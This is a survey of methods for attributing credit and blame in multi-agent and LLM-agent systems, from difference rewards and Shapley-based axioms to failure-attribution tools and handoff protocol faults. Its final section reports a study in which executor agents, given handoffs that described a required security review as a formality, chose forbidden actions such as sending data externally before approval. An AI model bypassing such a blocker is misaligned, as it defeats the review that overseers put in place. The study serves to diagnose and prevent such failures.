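Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that are followed by high rewards. When several agents share one reward, each sees only how well the team did. If nine agents act well and the tenth ruins the job, all ten get the same low reward, and nine of them learn to avoid something they did right. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much of the shared reward is due to each agent. Assigning blame looks like the same problem with a loss to divide instead of a reward, so it is natural to try the same tools.

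### One reward for the whole team

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed giving each agent a difference reward. If G is the team's reward and z is everything the agents did, agent i receives

D(i) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default action)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any action that raises D(i) raises the team's reward by the same amount. Much of the noise from the other agents also cancels out.

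In 2018 Foerster and colleagues replaced the default action with an average over the agent's own habits. Their method is COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, and its signal is called an advantage:

A(i) = Q(s, u) − Σ π(a | h) × Q(s, u with agent i's action replaced by a)

Q(s, u) is the expected total reward if the agents take the joint action u in situation s and then follow their current policies. The sum runs over every action a open to agent i, and π(a | h) is the probability that the agent picks a after the history h it has seen.

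In the case of the wrong account number and the skipped check, harm requires both agents to act wrongly. The team's reward is −1 if the money goes to the wrong account and 0 otherwise. If the default is the correct action, each agent's difference reward is −1 − 0 = −1, and the two add up to −2 for a harm of 1. If the default is to do nothing, the writer still scores −1, because there is no payment without an order. But the checker scores −1 − (−1) = 0, because doing nothing means skipping the check, as it actually did.

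For COMA, we assume the writer gets the number wrong one time in ten and the checker acts after seeing the order. Every row below describes the same failed run, which contains two mistakes.

| How often this checker skips | Writer's advantage | Checker's advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | −0.09 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| 9 times in 10 | −0.81 | −0.10 | −0.91 |
| always | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

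The checker that never checks gets no blame, because skipping was normal for it. The writer's score also depends on the checker's habits, since a wrong number is a small risk when a good checker comes next. The totals fall short of −1 by the harm already expected from these habits. If the two agents acted at the same time, the first row would give each −0.90, a total of −1.80.

None of this is a defect in a training signal. COMA can subtract any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's current action without changing the average direction of learning, so the baseline can be chosen to reduce noise. When assigning blame, however, the baseline is the standard of conduct, so a checker should be compared with one that checks, not with its own past behavior. COMA also estimates Q with a neural network, called a critic, that is trained on past runs and therefore has the least data on rare failures.

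In the refund case both advantages are zero, just as every score was when Shah's method redrew the agents' choices.

### Axioms for blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ask what properties a blame score should have, without considering learning. They start from the team's loss, the gap between its average performance and the best it could achieve. For any group of agents S, Δ(S) is the improvement the group could make by behaving as well as possible while the other agents behave as before, so the baseline is the best available behaviour rather than the usual one.

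Several of their axioms match those behind the Shapley value, such as symmetry and efficiency (here, scores that add up to the loss). They add performance monotonicity, which says that an agent's blame must not rise if the agent changes its behaviour and the team does at least as well. They prove that no method can satisfy this together with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that never affect the loss.

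The Shapley value satisfies the other three properties but not performance monotonicity. In one test, an agent moved around a grid while a partner could override its moves for a penalty, using a model of the agent to plan the overrides. The partner's Shapley score was not lowest when that model was accurate. The partner could therefore have reduced its blame by planning with an inaccurate model, which is a bad incentive for an accountability system to create.

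Two other methods give up efficiency instead. Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could make alone, so it is a difference reward whose default is the agent's best behaviour. Average participation takes each group S, splits Δ(S) equally among its members who matter to at least one group, and averages the results. The scores below follow from these definitions, and each agent in a pair gets the same score.

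| Failure | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted budget | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Wrong number, skipped check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| File sent twice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Cents and dollars | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Like leave-one-out, the two methods that give up efficiency can distinguish the budget, the payment and the leak from one another, though average participation leaves two-thirds of the leak unexplained. Neither method can distinguish the refund from the skipped check. Δ(AB) assumes that two agents who change together make the best joint change. They would therefore agree on one unit, so the clash that produced an interaction index of −2 never occurs.

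The team's own experiment shows the same pattern with four agents. Marginal contribution assigned zero blame to every agent when at least two had to change to improve the result, and it assigned more total blame than there was loss when any one of them could have fixed the problem.

An investigator usually has only an estimate of how the agents behave, and treating the best estimate as certain has typically put too much blame on at least one agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest blame score consistent with the evidence, which leaves more of the loss unassigned. They name this method after William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish an innocent one.

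### Would the other agent have done the same?

These scores describe average performance, but an investigator often needs to explain one bad run. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, look for causes in a single run. One of their examples shows why it matters how other agents would have responded.

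A difference reward can blame an agent that could not have prevented a failure, because it holds everyone else's actions fixed. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. With the poison still in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim, so a difference reward would blame the bodyguard. An influential definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death for the same reason. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

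The replacement definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the changed run. The remaining actions form the contingency, which also has to change but isn't part of the cause. In the simplest scoring rule, which goes back to Chockler and Halpern, an agent's responsibility is m/k, where m is the number of its actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If there are several causes, the agent gets its highest score across them.

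Changing either the wrong number or the skipped check would have saved the payment, so each agent scores 1. Stopping the leak requires changing both emails, so each sender scores 1/2. But if the later sender had seen the earlier email, its own email would become a contingency and that sender would score 0. In the refund case, each agent scores 1 although neither made a mistake, because the score depends only on whether a different action would have helped.

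The Halpern–Pearl definition can produce too many causes. In the card game Goofspiel, most runs had at least 13 causes, though each run had only 12 actions. Correcting for the problems that Triantafyllou and colleagues identified changed the agents' scores by a maximum total of between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring rule. A follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), uses a form of tree search to find causes with less computation.

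### Effects that travel through another agent

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) offers the most useful idea here for diagnosing interactions. It considers an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would have saved them. The other treatment may have been better medicine, or it may have been so odd that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen something else that worked. The total effect of changing the recommendation is the same in both cases.

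To separate the two, they compare three versions of the run:

1. The AI makes the other recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The run happens as it did.
3. The AI acts as it did in the original run, but the clinician does what they would have done in version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. In a simulator, the team searched failed treatments for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. With a clinician who had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of such changes to the AI's recommendations had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, crediting the AI with the whole effect would have been misleading.

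The same calculation distinguishes two failures that nearly every per-agent score has treated as the same. In the first, changing the intake agent's message from "5000" to "50" makes the payments agent pay $50. If the message stays "5000" but the payment is held at $50, the customer still gets the right refund, so the whole effect of the message comes through the payments agent's response. In the second, the account number is wrong, and we assume the payment goes out automatically once the checker has finished. Correcting the number would fix the payment, but the checker skips its check whether the number is right or wrong, so the effect through the checker is zero.

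This shows which link the harm passed through, but not whether that link was faulty. If one agent invents a discount and an invoicing agent copies it, all the damage occurs through the invoicing agent, but the mistake belongs to the agent that invented the discount.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's total effect into a part that occurs through all agents' later actions and a part that occurs through the state of the world. In one simulated case, a clinician who overrode the AI at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. Later decisions by the clinician and the AI accounted for 45.6% of that effect (0.374 of 0.82), and changes in the patient's condition accounted for the remaining 0.446.

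The division of the effect between the agents and the state depends on which is counted first, much as Shapley scores do before they are averaged. The formula first measures the effect of the agents' responses with the state held fixed, then the added effect of letting the state change too. Suppose a different action by the intake agent would correct the amount in a shared record and also prompt the payments agent to read that record, and the refund is right only if both happen. The agents' response alone changes nothing, so the agents' share is 0 and the state's is 1. Counting the state first would reverse these shares. The formula has no separate term for the part of the effect that requires both.

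The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among individual agents. This hides more, because an effect that needed two agents' responses is reported as two separate scores. An investigator looking for a faulty interface should stop before this step and keep the effects for single agents and for groups.

### Two frameworks from 2025

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines several of these tools. It learns a causal model from records of past behaviour, replaces each agent with one that acts at random, and measures how much the outcome changes. It also computes Shapley values and scores for pairs of agents, and writes an explanation in plain English. Weinberg tested it on 90 episodes of four small tasks, with two or three simple agents that were not language models. MACIE averaged 0.79 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. The claim that it is 50 to 100 times faster than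 other methods is weaker, because the comparison uses runtimes estimated from other publications.

The pair score is the more serious problem because its labels are the wrong way round, at least for two agents. The score is the loss from replacing both agents minus the losses from replacing each one alone. If the agents can succeed only together, all three losses are 1 and the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which MACIE labels interference or redundancy. If either agent is enough, replacing only one causes no loss and the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, which MACIE labels cooperation.

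A separate index of teamwork is hard to interpret when scores are negative. MACIE gave a navigation team +0.461, which Weinberg reads as 46% better than the sum of its members, but the team's score was −73.4. As published, the formula gives a positive value for a negative score only when the team did worse than that sum. The code may use absolute values, which would remove the problem. Still, both positive results come from tasks with negative scores, so they are poor evidence that MACIE can detect teamwork.

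Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, designed a framework for language-model agents, though they have not yet tested it. After a successful run, it gives each agent its Shapley value and divides that among the agent's messages. A judge marks each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution. A message's share is

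r = φ × [1/k + λ × (mark − average mark)]

where φ is the agent's Shapley value, k is its number of messages and λ controls how much the marks matter. An agent with a credit of 0.6 and three messages marked +1, 0 and −1 would, with λ = 0.2, receive 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. The shares always add up to the agent's credit.

After a failure the reward is zero, so there is no credit to divide, and Yang and colleagues look instead for the first error. They locate it by binary search, with a judge deciding at each point checked whether the run was still on track. The framework then pairs the harmful message with a better one for training. Later messages can still earn approval for trying to repair the damage, which is an improvement on treating everything after an error as bad.

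But repairs can also make a binary search miss the first error. Suppose an eight-step run goes wrong at step 2, recovers at step 4 and fails for good at step 7. A binary search that starts at step 4 finds the run on track, looks only at later steps, and returns step 7 instead of step 2, though step 7 may be the more useful answer.

The blame half of the framework thus goes back to blaming one agent at one step. In the refund case, a judge that flags the message would train the intake agent to prefer "50" to "5000", and so to break its specification. Yang and colleagues list three related works from 2026, saying that SHARP applies Shapley credit to teams, while ELPO and CausalFlow deal with the errors of single agents.

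### What the calculations need

To separate effects by path, an investigator needs a simulator or a faithful replay of the run, in which they can change one action, let the other agents respond, and then force those responses in another rerun. To find out what would have happened in this particular run, the investigator also has to keep chance events the same. This requires an assumption about chance, because two causal models can fit all the available data yet disagree about the answer.

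Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve this by ordering the possible values of each variable and assuming that a higher random draw never produces a lower value. In their tests on a system whose true answers they knew, the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate. Eight treatments can be put in some order, but it is hard to see what the right order would be for all the messages a language model might write. An investigator could average over many reruns instead, but the average would describe how such runs usually go, not what would have happened in the run that failed.

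The refund case needs no such assumption because both agents do the same thing every time, so three runs are enough. The third run has to force a $50 payment while the message still reads "5000", so the shop should run it on a test copy of the payment service.

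## What does a graph of messages show about where a failure came from?

Replaying the refund is easy because its trace has only a few steps. In a run of 130 steps, an investigator first needs to know which steps could have affected the outcome. The order of the trace is a poor guide, because step 90 may use the output of step 12 and nothing in between. A message graph records which steps used which outputs. Each node is usually a step, and a link runs from an earlier step to a later one that used its output.

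### Building the graph

The refund case needs four nodes: the customer's email, the intake agent's order, the payments agent's request to the payment service, and the service's confirmation. Three links join them in a line.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of link. Protocol relations follow from the conventions of the software, such as a task and the agent that carries it out, or a tool request and its result. In DeFA, a language model works out these conventions from the log's format, and an ordinary program then uses them to pair up the steps. A semantic dependency exists when a later step uses an earlier value or conclusion. A log can show that a message reached an agent, but it rarely shows that the agent relied on it, so a model has to infer these links by reading the text.

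*GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) has agents name their sources as they work. In the resulting graph, each node is a piece of information instead of a step, and each link is a citation. This reduces guesswork somewhat, but an agent may forget a source or cite one that made no difference.

| Link in the refund case | Kind | How a tool finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Email to order | reused information | a model infers it, or the agent cites the email |
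| Order to payment request | handoff, with reused information | the log may show delivery; a model infers use |
| Payment request to confirmation | tool request and result | the log's own conventions |

The graph has the same nodes and links whether the order contains "5000" or "5000 cents". An investigator therefore can't tell the failed run from the repaired one by the graph's shape, and has to examine the content of the messages sent along each link.

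### Screening suspects with CHIEF

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present CHIEF, which analyzes a recorded run without rerunning it. A language model does the main work:

1. It divides the run into subtasks and summarizes what each agent saw, thought, did and produced.
2. It links consecutive subtasks, the agents within each subtask, and the steps that pass data to one another.
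3. It writes a checklist for each subtask, covering the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to verify and the conditions for accepting the result.
4. It works backwards from the last subtask, comparing results with checklists, and collects suspect subtasks, agents and steps.
5. It screens the suspects and chooses one.

CHIEF first applies a local rule to check whether the error started at the suspect step or came from an earlier one. If the agents got stuck in a loop, it then checks whether the planner kept repeating a failed instruction or another agent kept mishandling good ones. In one example, a web agent reports that version 1 of something is out of date and links to version 2, but the planner keeps ordering searches about version 1, so CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner. CHIEF also traces data back to the step that first turned good input into a bad result, and it discounts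 errors that a later step corrected.

Under the local rule, a step is at fault if it received valid input and produced incorrect output, and no earlier step explains the error. In the cents and dollars case, neither agent is at fault under this rule, because each received valid input and produced correct output according to its own specification.

CHIEF's checklists come from the task and the run, however, and not from the agents' specifications. The model would probably notice that the customer should have received $50, and its verdict would then depend on how it read the order:

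| How the judge reads "5000" | Intake agent | Payments agent | Local blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each agent's own specification | correct output | correct output | nobody |
| As cents | correct output | valid input, incorrect output | payments agent |
| As dollars | valid input, incorrect output | error inherited from the order | intake agent |

The judge wouldn't notice the problem from the link between the two steps either. CHIEF describes the data at both ends of such a link and records its type (text, number, list or true/false), but it has no separate field for a unit. Both ends would read "amount=5000, numeric", so they would match exactly.

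### Separating propagation from loops

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EMFA. To find possible sources of a failure, EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer, and follows links backward to every step that fed into it. A model then reads those steps in order and marks where a deviation entered, which steps passed it on or changed it, and whether any step corrected it.

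Some failures leave no such path because the agents repeat one unsuccessful attempt until the run ends. EMFA searches for these loops separately and looks for the earliest step that started or sustained each one. (They are stalls, unlike the feedback loops that amplify a disturbance.)

Each search yields at most two suspects. For each one, the model judges, again without a rerun, whether a small correction would have prevented the failure. EMFA then returns one agent and one step.

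Without the loop search, the share of correct steps fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the short runs in Who&When. On the long runs, where loops have more time to develop, it fell only from 32.8% to 31.0%. Removing the search also cut the maximum number of suspects from four to two, so some of the drop may come from having fewer suspects rather than from ignoring loops.

### Auditing each handoff

A link in a message graph shows where information came from but not whether the receiver used it correctly. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart, but the next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy. The graph would contain the same link if that agent had copied the answer correctly.

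*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore audits how agents use their sources. It uses a model called Jev, which assigns probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing text. For each event in the run, Jev picks the earlier event that the current one mainly depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, or picks "none". BLADE then classifies how the agent used up to two likely sources for each event. The nine possible answers include faithful use, misinterpretation, treating an unverified claim as fact, and passing on an existing problem. Finally, Jev receives the whole run with these findings and picks the decisive step, which may be one that the audit didn't flag.

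This audit comes closest to finding the fault in the refund. It checks information against the unit that the task requires, and it attaches each finding to a pair of steps. If the task mentions $50, the audit might report that the payments agent used the order in the wrong unit, or that the intake agent misread the email. But the audit takes its requirements only from the task, and every label describes what the receiver did, so it has no label for a sender and receiver that followed different specifications.

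The audit was much more informative about errors that researchers had injected than about natural ones. Guo and colleagues also used Who&When Pro, a newer dataset with injected errors. On its Magentic-One runs, a decision that the audit flagged as introducing an error was the decisive step 59.5% of the time, against 9.8% for unflagged decisions. On the original Who&When, which has natural failures, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%.

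### How much does the graph add?

The table gives scores for several of these methods on Who&When's 58 long runs and 126 short ones. For comparison, it includes AgenTracer, which doesn't use a message graph. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained this model on replayed runs and deliberately introduced faults. No method in the table was given the correct answer to the question the agents were trying to answer.

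| Method | Model | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | as reported in the CHIEF comparison | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Whole log at once | Jev | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| AgenTracer | its own, trained | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| GraphTracer | its own, trained | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
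| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

EMFA beats CHIEF at finding the step on long runs by two runs out of 58, and the two methods used different models. When EMFA uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4o, its score on long runs drops to 24.6%, below CHIEF's. We therefore can't tell from the table which graph is best.

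The fairest comparison is within BLADE's experiments, where every method used Jev. BLADE found the right step in four more long runs and five more short runs than a method that read the whole log at once. Links without the audit gave smaller gains, and they lowered the score on the Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro from 78.7% to 78.4%. Guo and colleagues also tested BLADE with the links and findings attached to the wrong pairs of events. On the short runs, this shuffled evidence scored 52.4%, one run better than correct links without an audit (51.6%). The test on Who&When Pro's 811 Magentic-One runs is more convincing, because BLADE scored 80.9% with the real evidence and 76.7% with the shuffled evidence.

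CHIEF's graph also needs the rest of the method. In a test where the model had the correct answer, adding only the graph raised step accuracy on long runs from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra structure overloads the model unless something guides its search. In the same setting, FAMAS, which has no message graph, had higher step accuracy than CHIEF on long runs (41.4% against 29.3%). FAMAS repeats the task and looks for patterns across the runs, and it used about eight times as many tokens.

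The methods in the table's first two rows don't use a graph, yet the second finds the right step on short runs 34 points more often than the first. A better model could explain the gap, but DeFA's results suggest another possible explanation. DeFA starts from suspicious steps, traces their sources and later effects, then chooses one. The figures below cover all 184 Who&When runs, with GLM-5.2 as the model.

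| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Many of the simpler method's wrong answers were off by one step. The model may have found the right place but miscounted, whereas Jev picks from a list of identified events and doesn't have to count. Allowing an error of three steps is generous when many runs have no more than ten. But a developer can usually work with an answer that is one step off, and counting those answers as correct reduces DeFA's lead from 35 points to about ten.

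GraphTracer's headline figures aren't safe to use. Its abstract claims up to 18.18% higher accuracy than leading models, and improvements of 4.8% to 14.2% in the agent systems it helps debug. The abstract of *AgenTracer* (2025), an earlier preprint by different authors, gives the same three figures for a different method. GraphTracer's introduction describes the 18.18% as its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When, but its table of Who&When scores has no row for that model. The scores in the comparison above are separate from these claims, but they also call for some caution, because Zhang, You and colleagues describe Who&When as having 127 test cases, which is the number of systems, not runs.

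### Links between kinds of error

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, build a graph whose nodes are categories of error instead of messages. They begin with runs in which annotators have marked several errors. A link from category A to category B requires two things. A must come first in at least 55% of the runs where their order is clear, and B must be more common when A is present:

P(B | A) − P(B | no A) ≥ 0.05

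A hard task might produce errors A and B without either causing the other. Hou and colleagues therefore use statistics to remove the less useful links between errors, then test each remaining link with a rerun. They rewrite the step that contains error A, rerun the reasoning that follows, and have a language model judge whether B still appears. They measure the effect of A on B as the resulting fall in how often B occurs. In these tests, fixing formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context, and fixing mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action reduced premature stopping.

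Of the interventions in the four main methods, only these act on links, but they leave out some routes because the rerun reuses the recorded tool outputs. If someone corrected the refund order to "50", the payments agent would request $50, but the recorded confirmation would still show a payment of $5,000.

To diagnose a run, a model first lists the errors it finds in the trace. EDGE then uses the graph to suggest errors that often follow those, and the model checks the trace for them. The benchmarks are TRAIL, with 148 runs labeled by error and location, and MAST, with 393 runs labeled only by error. The baseline is the same model without the graph. The F1 score falls when a method misses real errors or reports false ones.

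| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, baseline F1 | With EDGE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, baseline F1 | With EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research questions | 33.5 | 42.1 | 37.1 | 30.3 |
| TRAIL, software repairs | 26.7 | 39.0 | 8.7 | 21.9 |
| MAST | 35.0 | 41.6 | 24.4 | 40.3 |

Most of the other models improved too. Hou and colleagues built the main graphs from the same runs they used for testing, but two models still improved on 25 TRAIL runs and 74 MAST runs that weren't used to build the graph. The models mainly got better at recognizing which kinds of error occurred. On TRAIL's research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for getting both the error and its location right rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. On MAST, seven of the eight models became less accurate overall because they reported more nonexistent errors along with more real ones.

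This kind of graph helps a team decide which recurring error to fix first. It is less useful in the refund case, because EDGE can only link errors that someone has marked, and an annotator who checked each agent against its specification would find none.

### What survives in the answer

Most of these methods use the graph as evidence and then return the same kind of answer as the earlier tools:

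| Method | What it builds | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | links among subtasks, agents and steps | one agent and one step, with a short reason |
| EMFA | propagation paths and loops | one agent and one step |
| BLADE | audited handoffs | one step and the agent that took it |
| DeFA | sources and effects of suspicious steps | one step, its agent and the kind of error, with an explanation |
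| GraphTracer | citations between pieces of information | a root item and a path to the failure |
| EDGE | links between kinds of error | several errors, with locations on TRAIL |

The Who&When benchmark encourages methods to trace a failure to a single mistake, because it gives credit for naming one agent and one step. CHIEF's final prompt asks for "the SINGLE most responsible reasoning mistake". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method on failures that build up from several small deviations.

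GraphTracer's path would be more useful to the shop than a step number, because it would lead from the intake agent's order to the payment and show the engineer both agents. But the path has to start at a root cause, which GraphTracer defines as information whose correction would remove the failure. Changing the order to "50" would do that, so the order becomes the root. EDGE could list two errors, but only by labeling each agent's correct action as an error.

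None of the six methods returns a faulty link as its answer, although some already record information about links. BLADE attaches its findings to pairs of steps, and DeFA records how each later step used the earlier one. A tool could print these records alongside its verdict. An engineer who read that the payments agent had treated the intake agent's 5000 as dollars would know to compare those two agents' specifications.

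### What the links leave out

A link shows that one step used another's output, but it doesn't show that a different output would have changed the result. If a fault had made the payments agent pay $5,000 whatever the order said, the agent might still have quoted the order, and the graph would look the same. Only a rerun with a different order could distinguish the two cases. If a model inferred the links, some may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that an invented link can carry through to CHIEF's final diagnosis.

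A graph of the messages shows that two agents sent the confidential file to the same outsider along two separate paths, so an engineer can see that blocking one path leaves the other open.

Messages that nobody sent are harder to represent. When the checker skips its check, no warning goes out, so there is no output to link to the payment. CHIEF partly makes up for this with checklists that include evidence the agents needed to verify, and EMFA does so by looking for required actions that are missing. GraphTracer can also miss messages that were sent but ignored, because it creates a node only for information that a later step cites. If an agent wrote that a refund looked too large and no later step cited it, the graph would leave out the warning, even though ignoring it may have been the failure.

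Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Suppose a marketing agent issues store credit from the same daily allowance that the payments agent uses for refunds. Once the allowance runs out, the next refund fails, but a graph of messages shows two unconnected chains. A graph can include the connection if the log records each agent's use of the allowance, and DeFA's links cover state as well as messages. But a graph of the intended messages in the Hugging Face incident would have left out the shared server the agents communicated through. An investigator should therefore list the files, databases, accounts and limits that agents share, and give each one its own node before drawing any links.

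## When is the handoff or protocol itself the faulty part?

None of the graph-based methods returns a faulty link as its answer, so an engineer who suspects one needs another way to decide. One test has three conditions:

1. Each agent meets its own specification.
2. The harm recurs when the engineer replaces either agent with another that meets the same specification.
3. A change to the contract alone removes the harm.

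The contract here is the protocol that the two agents share.

To check the first condition, the engineer needs specifications written before the failure and has to compare each agent's steps with that agent's own specification. A vague specification makes the condition too easy to meet. If the payments agent's specification didn't mention units, the agent would comply whether it read the order as dollars or as cents.

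Testing the second condition requires reruns that replace one side at a time with a different model or another developer's agent. In the cents and dollars case, any intake agent that follows the specification writes "5000". But a payments agent that holds every payment above $1,000 for review could also meet its specification and would stop the overpayment. That agent does more than its specification asks. Replacing the original with it would show one possible repair, but not that the original agent was at fault. The condition therefore applies only to ordinary replacements.

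Testing the third condition means changing the shared rule while keeping the models, tools and task the same. This is hard with language models because the rule is often a paragraph in each agent's prompt, and an extra sentence about units might just make the model more careful in general. A control run with an extra sentence about something else helps to separate that effect from the effect of the rule. The third condition isn't enough on its own, either. A rule that every discount must cite its source could keep the invented discount off the invoice, even though the first agent would still have invented it.

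### Four kinds of interface fault

A message schema lists the fields a message must contain and the type of value each one holds. Whether it can catch a fault depends on the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Example in the shop | Does a schema catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | the order never arrives, or arrives with its end cut off | not a lost order; a cut one only if the cut breaks the format or removes a required field |
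| Form | the amount is missing, or reads "fifty" | yes |
| Meaning | cents read as dollars; a requirement read as advice | only if the schema makes the sender state the unit or status |
| Order | two agents wait for each other; a refund goes out twice | usually not, because it checks one message at a time |

The duplicate refund can also meet the test for a faulty interface. Suppose the intake agent's specification says to resend an order if no confirmation arrives, and the payments agent's says to pay every valid order. If a confirmation gets lost, the customer receives two refunds even though both agents followed their specifications. Numbering each order and requiring the payments agent to pay each number only once would prevent this.

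Zhou and colleagues built a finer classification from 31 standards and earlier studies. It has 29 categories: 20 sources of trouble in the hardware and network, seven families of fault visible to a receiving agent, and two groups of consequences for the system. The separation matters because the source can't be determined from the symptom alone. In their tests, a fixed network delay appeared to the agent as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Their category for altered meaning covers content that changes or gets attached to the wrong task in transit. The refund order arrives exactly as sent, so its fault is of a kind that their experiments didn't inject.

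They intercepted messages when an agent requested an action, when a result came back, and when an agent handed its evidence to whoever verifies it or makes the decision. Faults that removed or delayed a whole message were usually easy to notice. Among failures with complete detection records, 2.3% of those caused by a lost request gave no immediate signal, while all of those caused by a lost evidence handoff gave one. The share with no immediate signal was 26.3% when the fault altered a message's content, and higher still when it removed part of the content, as the first section reported.

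Whether a run succeeded also depended on when the result was lost. In 110 matched runs on website administration tasks, the fault removed a result while the agents were still working through a series of pages. A later table of results still arrived in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which no later table arrived all failed. When the same fault hit the final evidence handoff in layouts with only one path, every run failed because no agent was going to look at the pages again.

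The overall failure rate of 80.2% includes more than wrong answers, because the scoring could also require the expected evidence. In one run on a Reddit task, the team gave the right answer but failed because three evidence fields were missing.

A better reason to distinguish the kinds of fault is that they need different repairs. Resending lost requests and suppressing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% on lost and repeated messages, but did little for damaged evidence. Checking the evidence and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100% when part of it was missing, and from 50% to 100% when it referred to the wrong item. Of 106 failures, the first repair alone rescued 67.9% and the second alone rescued the rest.

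### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

A handoff can mention a requirement without conveying that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied blockers, which are requirements that forbid an action until they are met. (This is a different study from the puzzle experiments in *The Collaboration Tax*.) In their opening example, an agent has to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires a security review that hasn't happened. A reviewer notices this, but the handoff then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

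Each test had three stages. A reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, a model wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action from the handoff and the task without seeing the full policy. The team ran 1,296 of these episodes with six model configurations, and the reviewer had identified the blocker correctly in every one. Permissions never changed. Only the handoff varied:

| Handoff | Runs | Blocker survived | Blocker weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
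|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly (all controls) | 336 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed several times | 72 | 2.8% | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 23.3% | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly framed as low risk | 72 | 23.6% | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 33.3% | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Past case offered as a precedent | 120 | 61.7% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
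| Compressed, with the key fields kept | 72 | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% |

(One run in the plan row fitted neither label.)

This design rules out three other explanations. The reviewer can't have missed the problem, because Sun and colleagues kept only runs where the reviewer caught it. Nobody can have granted approval in the meantime, because the permissions stayed fixed. The controls used the same tasks and models, so the forbidden actions can't come from an executor that ignores clear blockers. The remaining explanation is the combination of how the handoff presented the blocker and how the executor read it.

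The last two columns show that repeated compression destroyed more blockers than leaving the approval to the next agent, yet led to about half as many forbidden actions. A plausible reason is that a compressed note only omits information, while a note that leaves the approval to the next agent gives the executor a reason to carry on.

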